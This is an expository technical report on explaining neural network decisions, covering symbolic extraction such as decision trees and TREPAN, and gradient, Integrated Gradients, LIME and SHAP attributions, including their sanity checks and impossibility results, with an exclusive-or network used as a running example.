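# Trees, Graphs, Automata and Equations as Explanations of Neural Network Decisions

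## What a symbolic explanation of a neural network is

A symbolic explanation of a neural network is a discrete, readable structure that accounts for how the network reaches its outputs. It may be a decision tree, a set of rules, a finite automaton, an equation, a program or a graph. Researchers build such explanations because a neural network has no source code that a reader could check to see why it produced an output. Training produces a large collection of numbers, and the network computes its outputs by arithmetic on them.

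The main alternative to symbolic explanation is attribution, which gives each input feature a number meant to measure how much it contributed to one output. If a network rejects a loan application, an attribution might give income a score of −0.4 and age a score of 0.1. A symbolic explanation would instead give a condition, for example that the network rejects anyone whose income is below one threshold and whose debts are above another.

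### Units, weights and layers

A neural network is built from units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The result is the unit's activation. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so relu(z) = max(0, z). Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

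Training sets the weights without anyone choosing their final values. It starts from random values and shifts each weight slightly, many thousands of times, in whichever direction reduces the error on a set of examples.

Exclusive-or makes a convenient small case. The function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its value is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the early kind, which draws one straight line through the space of inputs, cannot compute it. Two hidden ReLU units and an output are enough:

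h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

f(x1, x2) = h1 − 2·h2 = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

The network answers "yes" when f exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | f(x1, x2) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no |

Jurafsky and Martin credit these weights to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their version adds a third ReLU at the output, which doesn't change any of the four values in the table. The network is small enough to check any explanation of it by hand, and this report will reuse it as a test case for several methods.

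### Why trained weights do not read as reasons

The exclusive-or weights are easy to follow because a person picked them. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, show what training produces on a task of nearly the same size. There are three inputs, x, y and z, each true or false, and the correct output is y if x is true and z if x is false. A person can write down a suitable network at once. One hidden unit outputs 1 when x and y are both true, the other outputs 1 when x is false and z is true, and the output unit outputs 1 if either hidden unit does.

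Poole and Mackworth then trained a network of the same shape for 10,000 passes through the data. With true as 1 and false as 0, it came out like this:

h1 = relu(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74)

h2 = relu(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84)

output = sigmoid(−4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2 + 4.95)

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. On the worst of the eight possible inputs, this network is off by 1%, so it has learned the task. How it works is harder to see from the weights. The constant 4.95 makes "yes" the default answer. Unit h1 pushes the output towards "no" except when x is false and z is true. Unit h2 is large only when x and y are both true, and then it outweighs h1. Both conditions of the hand-written network are therefore present, though h1 marks its condition by being zero. According to the textbook, another training run can give quite different weights, and weights that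 are easy to explain "do not arise in practice".

That network has eleven weights and biases. The chapter's next example has 407,050. It recognises handwritten digits, using 784 pixels as input and 512 hidden units, and classifies 97.0% of its test images correctly. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2021) cites the image classifier AlexNet for its size, which is 62 million weights and biases.

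Size is only one reason neural networks are hard to understand. In their review *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) point out that a network spreads what it has learned over many parameters, so no single weight corresponds to a rule, and that each layer applies further non-linear steps to the output of the layers below. They also mention shortcuts, where a network may rely on a correlation that predicts well but means nothing to the people affected by the decision. The correct explanation of such a network will look wrong, which is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by how sensible they look.

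### What counts as symbolic, and five kinds of structure

*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) uses three conditions from earlier work to define a symbolic representation. First, it must have a set of symbols. Second, it must have a grammar that lets people combine them, possibly without limit. Third, every symbol and every permitted combination must have a meaning in the subject at hand. Although numbers are symbols, the arrays of numbers inside a network typically fail the second condition because the designer fixes their size in advance, and the third because a single entry means almost nothing apart from its neighbours.

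Five kinds of structure that meet these conditions matter most here, and they suit different questions.

- A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input features, ending in an answer, and it suits the question of which conditions lead to a given decision.
- A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads symbols one at a time and accepts or rejects the string, which makes it a way to ask what a network must keep track of as it reads a sequence.
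- An equation relates quantities by a formula, so a reader can ask how the output changes as an input grows, including at values outside the data.
- A program is a list of instructions in order, and it can answer by what steps the network gets from input to output, for inputs of any length.
- A graph, in the sense used here, shows internal components of the network and the connections between them, and it addresses the question of which parts produce a given behaviour.

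A small program from Stan and colleagues illustrates what a reader can do with such a structure. A score starts at zero, a fever adds two points, a cough adds one, and the program returns "yes" if the score reaches two. A reader can work out that the cough never affects the result, because the score reaches two if and only if there is a fever. This fact follows from the program's structure, though no single line contains it. A reader can derive other facts in the same way, including what would happen if the threshold were three.

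Zhang and colleagues make a related argument that logical rules explain more than attribution does, because a map of important pixels still leaves the viewer to make up the explanation. Their argument is limited because it rests on form. Their definition counts the Linux source code and a very deep decision tree as interpretable, even if nobody could hold either in mind. Stan and colleagues are more cautious. They hold that symbolic form alone guarantees nothing, and that comprehension depends on how large the structure is, which notation it uses and whether its terms mean something to the reader. The second view seems safer, because an explanation has to be a good deal shorter than the thing it explains. The exclusive-or network above is itself an equation, and one could use the same procedure to write out the digit classifier as an equation with 407,050 constants.

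### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

Many symbolic explanations are surrogates, which are simpler models trained to imitate a network's outputs. They are usually judged by fidelity, which *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) defines as the percentage of test examples on which the extracted tree and the network give the same classification. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with the correct answers. A surrogate with perfect fidelity repeats all of the network's mistakes, as it should, because its purpose is to imitate the network.

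A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. Suppose the rule "yes if x1 or x2 is 1" is a surrogate for the exclusive-or network. It agrees with the network on three of the four inputs in the table, a fidelity of 75%. On a test set without the input (1, 1), its fidelity is 100%.

An explanation can match a network's answer on every possible input without describing how the network computes it. The formulas "(x and y) or (not x and z)" and "(not x or y) and (x or z)" are logically equivalent, and both match the hand-written network for "if x then y else z" on all eight inputs. But the network's hidden units compute "x and y" and "not x and z", and no unit computes "x or z". If an engineer disabled the unit for "not x and z", the network would answer "no" whenever x is false. We can predict this from the first formula, which contains that condition, but not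 from the second, which has no part corresponding to the disabled unit. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes internally, and establishing it requires experiments on the network's interior.

The literature does not distinguish faithfulness from fidelity. Stan and colleagues write that an extracted model should "faithfully reproduce" the network's decisions, which is fidelity in the sense used here. The formal definitions in both reviews also cover only behaviour. Stan and colleagues define extraction as a process that leaves the network unchanged and returns a symbolic model that approximates its predictions on some target distribution of inputs. Ciatto and colleagues define it as an algorithm whose output reflects the network's behaviour "with high fidelity". Both definitions therefore allow a model that matches the network's outputs but computes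 them differently.

How much an explanation can show beyond a network's behaviour depends partly on what the extraction method examines. Some methods, which Ciatto and colleagues call pedagogical, use only the network's outputs for the inputs they submit, so in principle they work on any classifier. Decompositional methods read the weights or activations, and each suits only a particular type of model. Nearly half of the 132 extraction methods that Ciatto and colleagues surveyed were pedagogical. Queries alone cannot show whether a tree extracted from them is faithful.

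Explanations can also be local, covering one decision or its neighbourhood, or global, covering the whole model. A decision tree can serve as both, since the whole tree explains the model and the path one applicant's data takes through it explains that applicant's decision. Zhang and colleagues treat the distinction as a scale, with explanations for groups of similar inputs in the middle.

These explanations are produced after training, so the literature calls them post hoc. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a small decision tree learned directly from data. Researchers disagree about whether this reduces accuracy. Ciatto and colleagues report that several experts have observed a trade-off between interpretability and predictive performance, while Stan and colleagues note that some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin, consider the trade-off a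 myth. If a readable model performs just as well, there is little reason to train an opaque one and then extract an explanation from it. Extraction is justified when the network performs better or is already in use.

### From expert systems to the present

People wanted to see a machine's reasons before modern neural networks existed. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned with if-then rules written by people, and could display those rules on request. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs for patients with meningitis or blood infections, could explain how it had reached a conclusion or why it was asking a question by citing the rules involved. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a book chapter revised from a 1977 paper, describes the design as a rule interpreter, a set of rules and a database, with an explanation component on top. Neural networks had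 no rules to cite, and from 1988 onwards researchers tried to extract some. By 1995 Craven and Shavlik could list about a dozen methods. Many of these needed a special architecture or training procedure, and others, by their account, typically produced rule sets "far too complex to be comprehensible". In 2016, as deep networks spread, the European Union adopted its data protection regulation and the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme on explainable AI. The best-known techniques of the mid-2010s, including LIME (2016), SHAP (2017) and saliency maps, mostly produced attributions. Interest in symbolic methods picked up again after 2019.

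The July 2026 review by Stan and colleagues covers 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025 and sorts them by when symbols are introduced. In 79 of them, researchers extract a symbolic account from a trained network. In 71, they inject symbolic knowledge during training, often by adding a penalty to the quantity being minimised. Training then minimises L + λ·L_sym, where L measures error on the task, L_sym measures how badly the network violates the given rules, and λ sets how much the violations count. The remaining 123 studies describe hybrids, in which a symbolic step is part of the running system. For example, a network might turn an image into a list of objects, and a logic program might then reason over the list. The number of studies per year rose from 9 in 2019 to 26 in 2020 and 57 in 2023.

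From here on, this report covers extraction, which did not share in the later growth. The review has 37 extraction studies from 2020 to 2022 and 35 from 2023 to mid-2025. These come from a sample, so the proportions are more informative than the totals. The reviewers kept only highly ranked journals and conferences, used an algorithm to pick 535 representative papers out of 3,749, and read from those. They acknowledge that their search terms could miss work that uses another subfield's vocabulary, which probably affects the coverage of some structures described above. The review cites 22 works under rule extraction and 13 under decision trees, but only nine for programs, logic and automata together. It has no separate class for equations fitted to a network or for graphs of its internal computation.

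## Attribution scores computed from gradients

While work on symbolic extraction levelled off, attribution became one of the main ways people inspect trained models, as Sarpong and Commey observe in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The simplest attribution score is the slope of the model's output with respect to an input feature.

### The gradient as local sensitivity

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input is a list of slopes, one for each feature. The slope for feature xi, written ∂f/∂xi, is the rate at which the output changes when xi changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Training software already uses a backward pass, which works back from the output through the layers, to find how the error depends on each weight. The same method, carried back to the input, gives the slopes for all features at once, however many there are.

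In a ReLU network these slopes are easy to interpret. As long as the same ReLU units are active, the network is a single linear function, and the gradient is the list of its coefficients. Researchers call a set of inputs with the same active units a linear region. In the exclusive-or network, both hidden units are active wherever x1 + x2 exceeds 1, and there the formula simplifies:

f(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1) = 2 − x1 − x2

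The gradient at (1, 1) is therefore −1 for each input. This is correct, since lowering x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, and lowering it to 0 raises the output to 1 and changes the answer from "no" to "yes". The slopes no longer reliably predict the output outside the linear region. If both inputs drop to 0, the simplified formula gives 2, but the network outputs 0.

A gradient can also be zero where a feature matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

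### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to get around flat spots. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal. The method follows the straight line from x′ to the actual input x, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

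Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral with an average over typically 20 to 300 points, each requiring one backward pass. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the rest. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the whole change in the output.

The usual baseline is a black image for pictures and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains nothing to recognise and gives an output close to zero.

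The method satisfies completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, so they have the same unit as the output. For one molecule in a drug-screening network, for example, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. The method also satisfies linearity, which means that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of the scores for those functions.

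Integrated Gradients is also implementation invariant, meaning that two networks with the same output on every input always get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this an advantage, since training can reach the same function with different weights. But it also means the scores carry no information about a network's internal steps, so they cannot establish faithfulness.

The 2017 paper presented Integrated Gradients as the only method of its class to satisfy a short list of such axioms. Others later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the claims with four sets of axioms, each of which only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a suitable class of methods. Users who want the axioms to hold can choose a method from such results, but the results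 don't establish whether completeness helps anyone who is asking about a decision.

### LIME and SHAP

Two well-known related methods need no gradients because they alter the input and record how the output changes. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), switches off random parts of the input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and runs the network on each altered version. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, keeping only a few features and giving more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original. This linear model is a surrogate for the network near that one input, and its coefficients are the attribution scores.

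SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, where the Shapley value divides a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the members and the output as the winnings. To find a feature's score, put the features in some order, add them one at a time, note how much the output changes when this feature arrives, and average over all orders. With M features and v(S) for the output when only the features in S are present, that comes to:

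φi = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP, LIME and several other methods share one additive form. They also showed that, within this form, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions, one of which is a version of completeness.

v(S) is hard to evaluate because most networks cannot run with a feature missing. One can replace the missing features with reference values, or average over their likely values given the other features. Sarpong and Commey point out that these choices agree only when the features are statistically independent. Computing the scores exactly is also slow, since the number of sets doubles with every feature, so Lundberg and Lee estimate them with a weighted regression much like LIME's.

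Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can differ even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign one half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

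### Why these methods spread

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write that gradient methods are popular partly because they are convenient, since any trained network already has a backward pass available and the model doesn't have to be changed. The axioms are another reason, because there is usually no correct answer to check an attribution against. LIME and SHAP work even on models without gradients, but they need more computation. In 2016, explaining one prediction of an image network with LIME took about ten minutes.

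Attribution also doesn't require features that people can name. A decision tree over raw pixels might test the value of pixel 4,071, a test that means nothing to a reader. A heatmap can be laid over the image, and the viewer interprets the regions it highlights. Researchers can also compute gradients inside a network, for instance to weight the edges in a graph of its computation.

Researchers have used these methods to find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that atoms with different neighbours had identical attribution scores in a chemistry network, and traced this to a flaw in the network's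 architecture. In both cases, the scores helped the researchers decide where to look, but they had to work out what was wrong themselves.

### The exclusive-or network at (1, 1)

A natural baseline for the exclusive-or network is (0, 0), where the output is exactly 0 and both inputs are off.

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum x1 + x2 grows from 0 to 2. Only h1 is active over the first half, and the output's slope with respect to each input is 1. Over the second half h2 is also active, and both slopes are −1. The contributions from the two halves cancel, so Integrated Gradients gives 0 to each input. The Shapley values are also 0, because each input raises the output from 0 to 1 when it is added first and lowers it from 1 to 0 when it is added second, for an average of (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

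Any method that is complete and treats interchangeable inputs alike must give both inputs a score of zero, because the scores must be equal and add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0. These scores correctly divide a difference of zero, but a reader who takes a score of zero to mean "this input made no difference" will be wrong about both inputs, since changing either one flips the answer.

| Method at (1, 1) | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
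|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| LIME | between −1 and 0 | between −1 and 0 |

The baselines (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) produce more informative scores here, but choosing either goes against the usual advice because the network outputs 1 at both. LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the combinations it queries. If it queries all four on/off combinations and weights them equally, both coefficients are 0. Both approach −1 as it puts less weight on (0, 0), the combination farthest from the input.

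Attribution gives one number per input, so none of these rows expresses the rule "yes if exactly one input is 1", which depends on both inputs together. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed interactions between features "or the logic employed by the network".

Methods often disagree on real models as well. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

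### The parameter randomization test

If a heatmap explains a trained network, replacing the network's weights with random ones should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights layer by layer, from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. Their networks included Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

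Plain gradients passed the test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark regions of an image. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produces cleaner-looking maps but failed. Its maps, and those of Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods, barely changed even when every layer was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without a trained model.

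In the Integrated Gradients map of one test photograph, the bird stayed visible after the weights of many layers had been randomized, although the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. The formula helps explain why the bird stayed visible. It multiplies each average slope by xi − x′i, so with a black baseline a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, and the map keeps some of the picture's shape.

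In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The maps from Integrated Gradients changed, mostly in sign, but still showed the outline of the digit. An analyst judging by eye could have accepted them as explanations of a working classifier.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the outcome depends on the task. If a picture contains only a single digit, a good map of the trained network highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may well do so too, so their similarity reveals little about the method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where a good map and a random network's map should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and the network had to identify either the digit or the shape. In another, each image showed two photographs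 side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks and highlighted the correct object.

The reply refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model altogether, but not the finding that a user of the method could not have told a trained network from a random one on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since a method can pass it and still be misleading.

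### An impossibility theorem

Networks that respond differently to the same change in input can get the same attribution scores. At (1, 1), f gets scores of 0 and 0. By linearity, so does the network with output −f, and so does a network that outputs 0 everywhere. But a slight increase in x1 lowers f, raises −f and leaves the constant network's output unchanged.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this happens for every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The paper treats the user as carrying out a hypothesis test. The hypothesis might be that the output rises with a given feature near the input, and the alternative that it falls. The user keeps or rejects the hypothesis based on the scores. Specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting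 it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures over all models under consideration.

A user who ignores the model and rejects with probability p has a specificity of 1 − p and a sensitivity of p. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by random guessing, and a fair coin is the case p = 0.5. According to their theorem, no test that uses only the scores does better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

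The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight on values outside that neighbourhood. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models, for which attribution works, do not.

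The proof follows the pattern of f and −f. Completeness makes the scores depend on the output at the baseline, so one can keep a model fixed near the input and change it farther away until the feature's score takes any chosen value. A model that rises with the feature near the input can therefore have the same score as one that falls. The user must reject the hypothesis with the same probability p for both models, so specificity is at most 1 − p and sensitivity is at most p.

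Bilodeau and colleagues give two responses to the objection that these models are contrived and would never arise from training. The first considers the simple models ax^n − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the true slope between a quarter and half of the time.

Their other answer is an experiment on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, covering wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone, and three were image collections. For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They checked the predictions by varying each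 feature by up to 10% of its range and running the network.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of the gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was near chance. The image result is less relevant to how people use heatmaps, because each test concerned ten single pixels, while people look at regions. The tabular results are harder to dismiss, because a feature in a table is something like a person's income, and people do read scores this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer drug trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect.

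The theorem does not rule out plain gradients for very small changes because a gradient does not depend on a baseline. It is the ratio of the change in the output to the change in a feature as the change in the feature approaches zero. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, a test based on the gradient can distinguish a sensitive model from an insensitive one with specificity and sensitivity of 1. Complete and linear methods fail at this task however small the neighbourhood is, because the output at a distant baseline still affects their scores.

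The gradient can fail for larger changes too, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Roughly 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method cannot replace a heatmap of a whole image.

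### Tests on language models

Studies of language models usually call an attribution faithful if the words it ranks highest are the ones the output depends on. This definition is looser than the one used in this report because it concerns only inputs and outputs. Even so, whether an attribution counts as faithful depends on how the tester removes the other words.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, with 500 examples each. It scored tokens (words or pieces of words) using either gradients or attention weights, the numbers that control how much a model draws on each earlier token. It kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction was preserved. It then repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of equal size. The win rate is the share of random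 sets that preserved less of the prediction than the highest-scoring tokens did, so 50% is chance.

Basu and Chakraborty removed tokens either by deleting them, which leaves broken text, or by replacing them with tokens from other examples. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate of attention scores across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

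Under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and scoring method did worse than chance, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. In these cases, the gradient often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the words that carried the meaning. But on the sentence-pair task, the base version of Llama 3.1 reached 97.2% with gradients under deletion and 90.1% under replacement, the best result in the study. A developer would therefore need to test gradient scores on the particular model and task before relying on them.

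*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains why neither gradients nor word removal gives reliable attributions. By its definition, a faithful attribution must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to the input, and the model must have seen such changes in training. Gradients don't meet the first condition because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while people want to know the effect of removing whole words. Methods that remove words don't meet the second, because the altered text is unlike anything the model has seen. The definition implies that the model should be trained on masked text from the start, which doesn't help with a model that already exists.

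To try to avoid broken text, some tests remove words only with some probability. In a popular version, a word's chance of being kept equals its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026) show in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this can reward a method for scoring every word highly. If every score is 0.9, about nine words in ten are kept, so the output hardly changes and the method looks good without having singled out any word. Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They applied it to Llama and Mistral models. Their own gradient-based method, Grad-ELLM, did well in tests that removed important words, but no method dominated in tests that kept them.

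In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attribution scores with the effects of interventions inside a network. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the internal activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into many features that people can often interpret. They trained a small classifier to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using these features, and scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the product of gradient and input. Then they changed each feature while GPT-2 was running and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

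With a non-linear classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the interventions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients each correlated at about 0.28 with the size of the interventions' effects, and none of the three methods predicted the direction. Part of this gap may come from the experiment's design, because the scores explain the small classifier while the interventions act on GPT-2. The result still shows that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

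Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that the cause of the change was known. They measured how often a method scored a changed feature above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. The figure was 0.792 when they had added a phrase expressing sentiment, but 0.520, close to guessing, when they had deleted a sentiment word.

### Adding second-order information

Some researchers try to improve gradient scores by including second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that a slope can be zero where a larger change would still affect the output, and that the curvature of the function can reveal this. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives. Their score for the influence of an earlier token on the next one is:

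score = M · (β·S + γ·I)

M measures how much attention flows from the token to the position of the prediction, S is the size of the token's second derivatives, and I is how far the predicted distribution moves when the token is masked. The constants β and γ set the balance between S and I.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on 2,000 paragraphs, each made of part of a story followed by a science passage containing the answer to a question. A good attribution should favour the science passage. On the model GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80, the next-best method 3.60 and Integrated Gradients −0.34, and the ranking was similar on three other models. These scores are puzzling because the measure is defined as the share of attribution on the science passage minus the share on the story. HETA's attributions are never negative, so its score cannot exceed 1 under that definition. The order of the methods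 is therefore more informative than the differences between their scores.

The test also measures whether high scores fall on the words a reader would expect, using words that two other language models marked as relevant. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between agreement with human annotations and their own measure of faithfulness. Pramanik and colleagues measured faithfulness with adapted versions of the probability-based scores that Huang and Chan criticise.

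It is also unclear how much the second derivatives contribute. Pramanik and colleagues motivate them with the smooth function log(1 + e^z), whose slope is almost zero when z is very negative. But the function's second derivative is never larger than its slope, so it is almost zero there too. In the exclusive-or network, every second derivative is zero inside each linear region, so the Hessian would add nothing to the plain gradient at (1, 1). Masking a token is a large change to the input and can change the output even where the function is locally flat, so some of HETA's advantage may come from the masking term.

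## Decision trees drawn from a network

A decision tree can represent the exclusive-or rule that attribution scores leave out. It tests x1, then tests x2 on both branches, and ends in four leaves labeled "no", "yes", "yes" and "no".

Researchers can get a decision tree from a network by fitting a tree to the network's outputs, using the network only to label inputs, or by using the weights to compute a tree that has the same output as the network on every input.

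### TREPAN

Ordinary tree learners such as CART and C4.5 grow a tree from the top. They look for the test that best separates the classes, split the examples by it, and repeat the search on each side. The lower nodes soon have few examples left. If every test halves the data, a thousand examples are down to about one per node after ten levels, so the tests chosen near the bottom depend mostly on chance.

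A network can label any input, so anyone who has the network can produce more labeled examples. TREPAN, the method in Craven and Shavlik's 1995 paper, does this by using the network as an oracle, submitting inputs and recording the labels.

TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers, including the wrong ones. Before choosing a test at a node, it counts the examples that reach the node and, if there are fewer than a set minimum, adds enough synthetic inputs to reach it. To make a synthetic input, it draws a value for each feature from a distribution estimated on the training data, subject to the tests on the path from the root, and queries the network for the label. TREPAN therefore has a reasonable number of labelled inputs for choosing tests even deep in the tree.

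The next step is to decide which node to expand. TREPAN grows the tree best-first, starting with the node where a further test could improve fidelity the most:

priority(n) = reach(n) · (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 90%, has priority 0.04. A node that 10% reach, with a fidelity of 50%, has priority 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. The order matters because the user limits the size of the tree. A node also becomes a leaf if the network almost certainly gives the same answer to every input that reaches it.

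TREPAN can combine several features in an m-of-n test, which holds if at least m of n listed conditions hold, for example at least two of fever, cough and headache. A tree with one condition per node needs five nodes for that example. To find an m-of-n test, TREPAN starts from the best test on a single feature and adds conditions one at a time, with or without raising m, as long as the test improves. An m-of-n test works much like a network unit with equal weights and a threshold.

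Such tests help with exclusive-or. Over the four inputs, testing x1 or x2 alone leaves one "yes" and one "no" on each side, so a learner that rates single conditions one at a time has no basis for choosing either as the first test. The test "at least one of x1 and x2 is 1" isolates (0, 0), where the answer is "no". Among the three remaining inputs, "both are 1" isolates (1, 1). The resulting tree has two tests and three leaves, and its fidelity on the four inputs is 100%.

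Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They limited each tree to 15 tests. Fidelity on test examples ranged from 85.7% for one of the DNA problems to 95.9% for the votes. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. On heart disease, accuracy was 71.0% for C4.5, 81.8% for TREPAN and 84.5% for the network. The network had apparently smoothed over some of the noise in a small data set, which helped the tree trained on its predictions.

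A tree with 94% fidelity still gives the wrong account of about one decision in seventeen. A user can check whether the tree and the network agree on a given input only by running both. The synthetic inputs can also cause problems, because drawing features separately can produce combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant man. The tree may then use some of its few tests to imitate the network on inputs that don't matter in practice. TREPAN reduces this problem by re-estimating the distributions in different parts of the tree.

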